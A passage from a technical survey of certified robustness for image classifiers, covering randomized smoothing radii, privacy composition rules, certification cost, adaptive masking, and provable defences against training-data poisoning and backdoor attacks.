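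| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67 | **49** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57 | 46 | **37** | **29** | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | **19** | **12** |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77 | 42 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 66 | **43** | **22** | 8 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 47 | 34 | **22** | **14** | – | – |

The zeros occur because the number of runs limits the radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.25, 100,000 runs cannot certify a radius above 0.95, so certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is zero however good the network is. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

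The matching ℓ∞ certificates are tiny. Dividing the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 by √d gives 0.009 on CIFAR-10, a little over two steps on the 256-level intensity scale, and 0.0013 on ImageNet, a third of a step. Zheng and colleagues measured radii of the same order.

Higher resolution increases the certified ℓ2 radius but not the ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that a classifier can average each 2-by-2 block of pixels in an image with twice the width and height. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so the classifier tolerates twice the σ and certifies twice the ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

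### Better formulas or better training?

Certified accuracy has also risen because researchers trained better base classifiers. For Laplace noise, the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* separates the two effects, because it also includes networks trained without noise. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, the certified accuracies are:

| Training | Lecuyer's formula | Tight formula |
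|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 10.6% | 12.8% |
| With noise | 55.7% | 60.4% |

The better formula adds 2 to 5 percentage points and noisy training adds 45 to 48. A network trained without noise classifies noisy images badly, and no formula can give a useful radius when $p_A$ is low. Lecuyer and colleagues also report near-zero certified accuracy when they trained without noise.

With Gaussian noise, however, PixelDP's formula cannot give a radius above 0.57σ, however the network is trained, so the larger radii in the 2019 table required the Rényi and tight formulas. But the rise on ImageNet from PixelDP's 40 per cent at a radius of 0.2 to 49 per cent at 0.5 does not measure the formula's contribution, because the network, the position of the noise and the training also changed.

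Li and colleagues improved the training by adding a penalty to the loss function for predictions that differ between an image and a noisy copy of it. Cohen and colleagues simply trained on noisy images, and found that certified accuracy fell if the training noise differed from the noise used for certification. Too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

More recent work often puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise. By post-processing, the two together count as one base classifier, so the radius formula does not change and the gain comes entirely from a higher $p_A$. The denoising step also makes it possible to use large pretrained classifiers.

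The denoiser makes errors, so the cleaned images can differ from those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle this difference. On MNIST, this raises certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25 from 89.8 to 92.0 per cent. Digits are far easier to classify than photographs, so this result does not indicate how much the method would improve certified accuracy on ImageNet.

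In the 2019 table, no single σ is best at every radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this by choosing σ separately for each image, from 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.5 and 1 on ImageNet. The radius formulas assume the same σ at x and at x + Δ, so such a method also has to ensure that an attacker cannot exploit the choice of σ. The ImageNet system combines a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier. The paper reports strong results at both small and large radii. Its experiments use 10,000 runs per image, which limits the radius to 3.20σ.

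*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports much higher ℓ1 certified accuracies for its own method on CIFAR-10, at 84.3 per cent for a radius of 0.5 and 76.1 per cent for a radius of 3. The best earlier method in its comparison, uniform noise with noisy training, falls from 69.8 to 29.2 per cent over the same range. The new method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network around the image.

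That calculation gives a guarantee only if the approximation error has a known bound. It also avoids the sampling ceiling, so it can produce a $p_A$ extremely close to 1. The radius then depends on rare, large noise values, which a local approximation may describe poorly. This could explain why the reported accuracy declines so little as the radius grows. Without an error bound, these figures are not comparable with certificates from counted runs.

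### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, using 100,000 runs per image on one RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at this rate would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

Returning the smoothed label without a radius is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 runs. The procedure then abstained on 12 per cent of images and labelled 65 per cent correctly, compared with 1 per cent and 69 per cent for 10,000 runs. An attacker can also exploit abstention. A perturbation just inside the certified radius may leave A only barely ahead, so the smoothed label is still A but the procedure often abstains because it has too few runs to confirm this.

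PixelDP's smaller radii need fewer runs. Lecuyer and colleagues typically used 300 runs, which took 0.42 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or 42 times as long as a single run. 25 runs were enough for a label without a certificate.

Several methods from 2024 reduce the number of runs by stopping early or by using fewer on easy images. They certify from actual noisy runs, so each image can still have its own guarantee. However, an ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval assumes that n was fixed in advance, so stopping as soon as the count looks good would make the bound too high too often.

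Park and colleagues go further and replace the runs with a second network, the surrogate. It sees the clean image once and predicts the probability q that the smoothed classifier assigns to its top label. The surrogate can overestimate this probability, so they measure the error on a held-out calibration set, using real noisy runs there, and choose an offset t that covers all but a stated fraction of the errors. The radius is then

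$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q-t).$$

The method's certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of what sampling achieves with up to 10,000 runs per image. The computation it saves on each image offsets its initial computation after roughly 100,000 images.

The surrogate still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one than sampling does. With sampling, the failure probability is at most β for every image, even one chosen by an attacker, because the only randomness is in the noise. The surrogate's failure probability is an average over images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, so its errors could be concentrated in one kind of image, such as dark photographs, or among the images that receive a certificate. If the permitted failure rate is 5 per cent and half of all images get a positive radius, up to 10 per cent of the certificates could be wrong.

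A more serious problem is that the radius applies to the smoothed classifier, while the deployed system returns the surrogate's label. On a clean image x, the two classifiers probably agree. But an attacker can search for a perturbation Δ that makes the surrogate mislabel x + Δ with high confidence. Such an image does not come from the calibration distribution, so the guarantee does not cover it. The surrogate may suit natural variation in images better than deliberate attacks, and in an adversarial setting it would be safer to check its labels with real noisy runs.

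### Stable labels and correct labels

A certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same within the radius, but that label may be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so measuring it requires the true labels, which the user does not have for a new image.

A large radius is still some evidence that the label is right. On CIFAR-10, Lecuyer and colleagues found that 93.9 per cent of predictions with a certified radius above 0.05 were correct. These predictions covered over 60 per cent of the images. They suggest that an application could act on these predictions and send the others to a person. The application would then also act on the 6.1 per cent that are wrong but stable within their certified radius.

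Attacks can also succeed outside the radius. For an ImageNet network with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17 per cent of the certified images, and within twice the radius for 53 per cent. The certificates are therefore conservative for many images, but for about half of all certified images they understate the true radius by less than a factor of two.

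The other limitation is the norm. Within an ℓ2 radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value over the full intensity range, or 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. This covers faint noise spread over a picture, but the sticker on the stop sign changes many values by a large amount. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of its 1,200 colour values by 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of 17.3, nearly six times the largest radius in the 2019 table. Lecuyer and colleagues note that norms cannot usefully describe some attacks.

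## How are radii derived for several noisy steps, or for altered training data?

When a classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image once, the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the tight radius, which no privacy definition can improve. Privacy definitions are still useful for systems with several noisy steps because they come with composition rules, which combine the guarantees of the individual steps. Some of these systems process an image twice, using the first result to guide the second pass, and others train on a dataset for thousands of noisy steps. Finding the best statistical test for such a system directly is often infeasible, but the composition rules need only a bound for each step.

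### How guarantees add up

Suppose a system produces a noisy output $m_1$ from the input and then a second noisy output $m_2$, which may depend on $m_1$ as well. Let P and Q be the distributions of the pair at two neighbouring inputs. The likelihood ratio of the pair is a product:

$$\frac{P(m_1,m_2)}{Q(m_1,m_2)}=\frac{P_1(m_1)}{Q_1(m_1)}\cdot\frac{P_2(m_2\mid m_1)}{Q_2(m_2\mid m_1)}.$$

The privacy loss is the log of this ratio, so the losses of the two steps add. If they never exceed ε₁ and ε₂, their sum never exceeds ε₁ + ε₂, which is the rule for pure DP. For Rényi divergences, raise the product to the power α and average over $m_2$ first. The inner average is at most $e^{(\alpha-1)\varepsilon_2}$ whatever $m_1$ was, so it comes out as a factor:

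$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\frac PQ\right)^{\alpha}\right]\le e^{(\alpha-1)\varepsilon_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_1}\!\left[\left(\frac{P_1}{Q_1}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\le e^{(\alpha-1)(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)}.$$

Rényi bounds of the same order therefore add. Under zCDP the bounds are ρ₁α and ρ₂α, so the ρ values add too. For Gaussian noise, the privacy losses are normal variables with variances μ₁² and μ₂², which also add.

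The last two columns of the table apply these rules to the running example, for a classifier that uses 16 independently noised copies of the same image.

| Definition | Guarantee for all steps together | Laplace noise, ℓ1 radius | Gaussian noise, ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure DP | $\sum\varepsilon_i$ | 0.24b | 0 |
| Rényi DP | $\sum\varepsilon_i(\alpha)$ at each order α | 0.52b | 0.48σ |
| zCDP | $\sum\rho_i$ | 0.52b | 0.48σ |
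| Gaussian DP | $\mu=\sqrt{\sum\mu_i^2}$ | – | 0.58σ |

With one look, pure DP certifies a radius of 3.91b for Laplace noise, and no method certifies a larger one. With 16 looks, the pure DP radius is 16 times smaller and less than half of the zCDP radius. The same cancellation favours zCDP when a perturbation spreads over many pixels, because 16 looks at one changed pixel are mathematically equivalent to one look at 16 equally changed pixels.

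For approximate DP, one can add the ε's and the δ's, but the resulting bound is loose. An exact answer requires the whole distribution of the privacy loss at each step, because the total loss is a sum whose distribution is the convolution of the separate distributions. Software can compute this convolution numerically for almost any mixture of mechanisms.

### A first look that chooses a mask

Lyu and colleagues used the Gaussian rule to build a classifier called Adaptive Randomized Smoothing. Their main theorem covers k noisy looks with noise scales σ₁ to σₖ, where each look may depend on everything the earlier ones returned. The label is safe within an ℓ2 radius of

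$$r=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

This is the tight radius for a single observation with noise of standard deviation σ = 1/√(Σ 1/σᵢ²), which is also the noise left after averaging k independent observations with the best weights. For the same $p_A$ and $p_B$, two observations with noise √2σ each give the same radius as one with noise σ, even if the second depends on the result of the first. These probabilities describe the output of the whole pipeline, so every run has to draw fresh noise for each observation.

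Earlier defences also adapted to the test image. One, by Alfarra and colleagues, picks σ separately for each image. Lyu and colleagues explain that its usual version is not sound because its analysis does not cover the whole process. An attacker's perturbation can influence the choice of σ as well as the prediction. Composition handles this by making the choice from a noisy output and counting that output's privacy loss in the total.

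Their system uses the first step to determine which pixels matter. It adds noise of scale σ₁ to the image and passes the result to a small network, which returns a mask w with a weight between 0 and 1 for each of the d numbers in the image. The second step multiplies the original image by the mask and adds noise of scale ‖w‖₂σ₂/√d. A base classifier then receives a weighted average of the two noisy images.

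The noise can shrink with the mask because of how an ℓ∞ attacker's change passes through it. If no number changes by more than r, the masked image moves by at most

$$\lVert w\odot\Delta\rVert_2\le\lVert w\rVert_2\,r .$$

Dividing this by the noise scale gives r√d/σ₂, in which the mask has cancelled out. The certified ℓ∞ radius is therefore the same for every mask:

$$r=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2\sqrt{d\,(1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2)}}.$$

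Suppose the relevant part of the image covers a ninth of it and the mask selects exactly that part. With σ₁ = σ₂ = √2σ, the noise in the second step is only 0.47σ, and averaging the noisy images from the two steps reduces the noise on the relevant pixels to 0.45σ. An ordinary smoothed classifier with the same radius formula would have noise σ on every pixel.

The factor √d remains. The first step still has the full noise, and the benefit comes entirely from a less noisy second step, which raises $p_A$. Masking does not help against an ℓ2 attacker, who can put the whole perturbation into the pixels that the mask keeps.

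The printed formula for the averaging weights omits the factor 1/d from the variance of the second look, so anyone reimplementing the system should recompute the weights. Wrong weights could reduce accuracy but would not invalidate the certificate, because averaging is post-processing.

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 images near the edge of larger, irrelevant background pictures, which raises d without adding useful information. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier labelled correctly at σ = 1, with no requirement on the radius.

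| Side of the whole picture, in pixels | Ordinary smoothing | Best alternative | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 48.0 | 48.0 | **49.3** |
| 48 | 42.5 | 45.1 | **47.6** |
| 64 | 41.3 | 42.2 | **50.4** |
| 96 | 33.8 | 41.3 | **56.3** |

They used only 200 test images, so a difference of one or two points means little, but a difference of 15 is well beyond chance. At lower noise and without a background, a fixed mask learned in training did slightly better than the adaptive one, presumably because there was little to remove.

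CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, provides a more natural test. The task was to detect whether the mouth is slightly open. Random cropping varied the mouth's position, so no fixed mask could suit every picture. At σ = 0.5, adaptivity raised ordinary accuracy from 91.0 to 94.3 per cent and certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 from 45.0 to 79.3 per cent. Certified accuracy rose much more because certifying that radius on these 160-by-160 images requires a $p_A$ of at least 0.987. Ordinary smoothing usually predicted the right label, but often with too few votes to certify it at that radius.

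The gains are much smaller on ImageNet. Certified accuracy rose from 48.9 to 50.5 per cent at a radius of 0.001 with σ = 0.5, and from 21.7 to 23.1 per cent at a radius of 0.005 with σ = 1. This may be because objects often fill much of an ImageNet photograph, leaving little to mask. The method also takes roughly twice as long to certify a CIFAR-10 image, about 26 seconds instead of 12. It therefore looks worthwhile mainly when the label depends on a small part of the picture whose position can vary.

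### Counting training examples instead of pixels

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data but not the test image. The database is then the training set, with one row per example, and the certified radius is a number of examples. The smoothed classifier trains the same kind of network many times with fresh randomness and returns the label that most of the trained networks give the test image. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so a privacy guarantee for the trained weights also covers that label.

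The usual way to train privately is DP-SGD, a noisy version of stochastic gradient descent that Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2023), in *Augment then Smooth*, set out its steps:

1. Put each training example into the current batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example in the batch, and shorten it to length C if it is longer.
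3. Add up these gradients, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_{\rm tr}C$ to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size.
4. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that the result indicates, and start again.

Clipping in step 2 limits how far one example can move the sum, and the noise in step 3 hides a movement of that size. Sampling helps as well, since a poisoned example is absent from most batches. When $\sigma_{\rm tr}/q$ is large, each step behaves much like Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma_{\rm tr}/q$. After T steps, adding or removing R examples then gives roughly

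$$\mu\approx\frac{R\,q\,\sqrt T}{\sigma_{\rm tr}}.$$

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) trains on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with batches of about 128 and $\sigma_{\rm tr}$ = 3. Eight passes through the data take 3,125 steps, so μ is about 0.048 per example. If 99 per cent of the trained networks predict A and the rest predict B, the tight Gaussian threshold is 2.33, and the prediction is certified against adding or removing about 48 examples. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

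Certifying a large radius requires training many networks. Even if 1,000 networks all agree, the confidence bound on $p_A$ limits the radius to 51 examples, and with 100 networks the limit is 31. Longer training also shrinks the radius, because μ grows with √T. At the same $p_A$, training for 15 passes instead of 8 would reduce a radius of 48 examples to about 35.

### From average accuracy to single predictions

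Ma, Zhu and Hsu used private training for certification in 2019, according to Rose and Oprea. They bounded the accuracy of the whole model, with an argument like the one PixelDP applies to average scores. Under ε-DP, for instance, an expected accuracy J cannot fall below $e^{-R\varepsilon}J$ after R changes to the training data. This bound covers the test set as a whole but does not identify which predictions are safe.

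In 2023, Liu and colleagues moved to individual predictions, using Rényi divergences and an improved group privacy analysis for the noisy, subsampled gradients of DP-SGD. Their analysis accounts for the sampling, which a general group privacy rule would ignore. A batch avoids all R altered examples with probability $(1-q)^R$, and the attack then has no effect on that step.

Saxena and colleagues object that the argument has a gap. The supporting theorem assumes that all R examples together move the sum of gradients by at most one clipping length C. Clipping only guarantees this for each example separately, so R examples can move the sum by RC. Their corrected bound treats each step as a subsampled Gaussian mechanism with

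$$q'=1-(1-q)^R,\qquad \sigma'=\frac{\sigma_{\rm tr}}{R},$$

in place of q and $\sigma_{\rm tr}$. The objection is right as they state it, because gradients from poisoned examples can all point the same way.

However, the correction makes the bound loose, because it treats every batch that contains any altered example as if it contained all of them. With the CIFAR-10 settings above and R = 50, about 12 per cent of batches contain at least one altered example, but almost none contain all 50. Saxena and colleagues avoid this by accounting for how many altered examples land in each batch. When an attacker adds R examples, they compare, at each step, a Gaussian centred at zero with a mixture of Gaussians centred at 0, 1, 2 and so on, weighted by the binomial probabilities of drawing that many added examples. Software then convolves the privacy-loss distributions over all steps and returns the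 privacy profile.

The table gives the radius from each analysis for those settings in the running example. The first two rows use the Rényi lemma, and the last uses the Gaussian approximation.

| Analysis of DP-SGD | Examples an attacker may add or remove |
|---|---|
| Rényi, corrected | 4 |
| Rényi, with the sum assumed to move by at most C | about 40 |
| Privacy profile | about 48 |

The label is safe at 40 in this example, since the profile certifies more than that, but the flawed argument does not prove it. The argument's bound also becomes less reliable as R grows, because q′ cannot exceed 1 while the attacker's true influence keeps growing.

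On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues report higher certified accuracy with the privacy profile than with the Rényi analyses. They fine-tuned a network that others had trained on ImageNet, so the certificates cover tampering with the fine-tuning data but not with ImageNet itself.

The certificate improves further if the attack is split into R + 1 cases, from R additions and no removals to no additions and R removals, and each case is checked separately. Pooling the cases would mean taking the largest δ at every ε, even though those values may come from different attacks that nobody can carry out at once. With the split, the certificate is tight for the noisy gradients. But the voting networks expose only their final weights, so the label may be safer than an analysis of every intermediate gradient indicates.

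Deep Partition Aggregation, by Levine and Feizi, is a much simpler defence. It divides the training set into N parts, trains one network on each, and takes a vote. Each altered example can affect at most one part. Saxena and colleagues reinterpret this as a mechanism that picks a part at random, and show that its privacy profile is δ = R/N for every ε ≥ 0. With N = 100, a 99-to-1 vote is safe against 48 alterations, as many as for DP-SGD above, and it requires only 100 networks and has no sampling error. But each network is trained on only a hundredth of the data, which makes such a lopsided vote harder to obtain.

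### Altering the training data and the test image together

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants examples in the training set so that the network later responds to a trigger, such as a small pattern, and then adds the trigger to a test image. One can certify against this by randomizing both training and testing and composing the two guarantees.

With DP-SGD in training and Gaussian noise of scale σ on the test image, the squares of the two μ's add. In the running example the label is safe as long as

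$$\left(\frac{R}{48.8}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{2.33\,\sigma}\right)^2<1 ,$$

which is a quarter of an ellipse. An attacker who has added 24 examples still has to move the test image by 2.03σ. This uses the Gaussian approximation again, and Saxena and colleagues compute the combined profile numerically instead.

For Deep Partition Aggregation, they give the combined profile exactly. If the test noise has profile δ(ε), the combination has

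$$\delta_{\rm joint}(\varepsilon)=\frac RN+\left(1-\frac RN\right)\delta(\varepsilon).$$

Under the formula, the attacker controls the outcome completely with probability R/N and otherwise can alter only the test image. With N = 100 and 24 altered examples, the running example's radius at test time is 1.81σ.

These certificates allow the attacker to change a training example in any way. If the attacker can only make small changes, adding noise to the training images should also help. Saxena and colleagues prove a bound for this case that multiplies the profile by the total variation distance between a Gaussian and a copy shifted by r. If K images may each move by r, the noisy training set as a whole moves by √K·r, so the bound uses √K·r in place of r.

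### A bound for randomly drawn training sets

Rose and Oprea (October 2026) designed their framework for such limited changes. They describe the attacker by four parameters: how many training examples may change, how far each image may move, whether labels may change, and how far the test image may move. The attacker may replace examples but not insert or delete them. The defence draws a random "bag" of k training examples for each network, adds noise to the images and optionally to the labels, and adds noise to the test image. The networks vote here too.

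Drawing k examples with replacement from n gives $n^k$ possible bags, and the distribution of the noisy training set is a mixture over all of them. For realistic n and k, its likelihood ratio therefore has too many terms to write down.

Their main theorem avoids the problem by comparing bags in pairs. The draw does not depend on what the examples contain, so the clean and altered datasets yield the same mixture weights, and each clean bag can be paired with the altered bag that has the same indices. Every f-divergence between two mixtures with equal weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between the paired parts. This average is the divergence that would result if the network also received the indices, and extra information can only make the clean and altered cases easier to tell apart.

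The average still has $n^k$ terms, but the divergence of a matched pair depends only on s, the number of altered examples in the bag. Grouping the bags by s leaves k + 1 terms. If m of the n examples are altered, s has a binomial distribution with k draws and probability m/n.

Gaussian noise shows how the calculation works. Suppose each altered image moves by at most $r_{\rm tr}$ in ℓ2 and the test image by at most $r_{\rm te}$. A bag with s altered images then moves by at most $\sqrt{s\,r_{\rm tr}^2+r_{\rm te}^2}$ in total, and the bound on the whole divergence is

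$$\tau=\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr[s]\;D\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,r_{\rm tr}^2+r_{\rm te}^2}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where D(μ) is the divergence between two Gaussians μ standard deviations apart.

Suppose each bag holds 100 images, σ = 0.5, each altered training image changes by at most 1, and the test image is unchanged. For the running example's vote of 99 to 1, the certified amount of poisoning varies considerably with the divergence used.

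| Certificate | Share of the training set an attacker may alter |
|---|---|
| Bags without noise | 0.67% |
| Noise, Rényi divergences above order 1 | 0.81% |
| Noise, hockey-stick divergence at $e^{\varepsilon}=1$ | 1.0% |
| Noise, hockey-stick divergence at the best threshold, $e^{\varepsilon}\approx9$ | **1.5%** |

Rényi divergences work poorly here because the rare bags with many altered images dominate the average. At order 2, a bag with three altered images contributes $e^{12}$ to the moment. A hockey-stick divergence cannot exceed 1, however far apart the two distributions are, so such a bag contributes at most 1 to the average. If the attacker may also move the test image by 1, the best certificate falls from 1.5 per cent to about 0.43 per cent, because that change alone takes up most of the available radius at σ = 0.5.

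Rényi divergences are still easier to combine, because they simply add when a step puts independent noise on an image and on its label. Hockey-stick divergences need a longer rule, which Rose and Oprea derive. Write $H_\beta$ for the hockey-stick divergence at threshold β. For two independent parts,

$$H_\beta=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\!\left[H^{(2)}_{\beta/\Lambda_1(z)}\right],\qquad \Lambda_1(z)=\frac{P_1(z)}{Q_1(z)} .$$

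Each possible outcome of the first part changes the threshold for the second, so the calculation requires the second part's whole profile rather than a single value. For flipped labels the outer average is a short sum, and for Gaussian noise the inner function has a closed form, so their combination is easy to compute.

### What the framework certifies in practice

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, adding noise certified a much larger share of altered examples than bags alone when each image could move by 1, but most of that advantage disappeared when each could move by 2. Larger changes would require so much noise that the networks could no longer learn, so it is better to use small bags that usually contain none of the altered examples.

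Their clearest improvement is over RAB, a defence by Weber and colleagues that adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set without drawing bags. The two were compared on a task that uses only the digits 1 and 7, with a backdoor attacker who can move each altered image and the test image by 1. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once the attacker could alter more than 0.5 per cent of the training set, while the new method kept over 45 per cent certified accuracy when the attacker could alter 2 per cent. Without bags, the noise must cover all the altered images together. If 600 of MNIST's 60,000 training images move by 1 each, the training set moves by √600, or 24.5. The running example would then need noise of σ = 10.5 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which would make every digit illegible. A bag of 100 images, by contrast, contains one altered image on average.

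Adding noise to the labels worked less well. It improved on plain bags only for tasks with two classes, such as telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, where it helped extend the certified share to 3.5 per cent. Rose and Oprea suggest this is because an image with noisy pixels still holds a lot of information, whereas the label is the only signal the network learns from.

The framework also exactly reproduces the certificates of two earlier methods. The match with one of them, BagFlip, shows that the mixture bound does not weaken the certificate when attackers can change only a limited number of pixels. The mixture bound is therefore a fairly safe shortcut, and the choice of divergence afterwards matters more.

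### Private training does not protect the test image

DP-SGD limits the influence of training examples, but not of the pixels in a test image. To measure the effect of this, Wu and colleagues applied ordinary Gaussian smoothing to privately trained networks, all of which satisfied (3, 10⁻⁵)-DP. The table lists certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25, as well as accuracy without noise for CIFAR-10.

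| Training | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.6% | 9.5% | 94.8% |
| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 3.3% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD with noisy copies | **95.7%** | **41.8%** | 87.6% |

The ordinary network also does badly on CIFAR-10, so privacy is not the main reason for the poor results. Neither network was trained on noisy images.

The remedy in the last row is to train on noisy copies, as for any smoothed classifier. But if each copy counted as a separate example, one person's image would influence the weights several times. Wu and colleagues therefore average the gradients of an image and its noisy copies before clipping. The average goes through step 2 of DP-SGD as a single gradient, so its influence stays within C and the privacy guarantee does not change. Smoothing at test time is post-processing, so it does not weaken the guarantee either.

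They also tried adversarial examples in place of noisy copies, and two extra penalty terms in the loss. None of these was consistently better than plain Gaussian noise, and training on adversarial examples took much longer. On CIFAR-10, noisy copies alone outperformed earlier methods for private and certified training, which had added autoencoders or denoising networks. At a radius of 0.7, the best version had more than twice the certified accuracy of the strongest earlier method.

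A privacy budget of this size gives only weak protection against poisoning. In the running example, the single pair (3, 10⁻⁵) certifies the vote against one altered training example. If the training behaves like a Gaussian mechanism, the full profile behind that pair would certify the vote against three. By the same approximation, the DP-SGD networks that tolerate 48 changes satisfy approximate DP with ε of about 0.15 at the same δ. Even then, the certificate applies only to a vote among many independently trained networks. A single private network is one draw from the distribution that the guarantee describes, and its label can change when one training example does.
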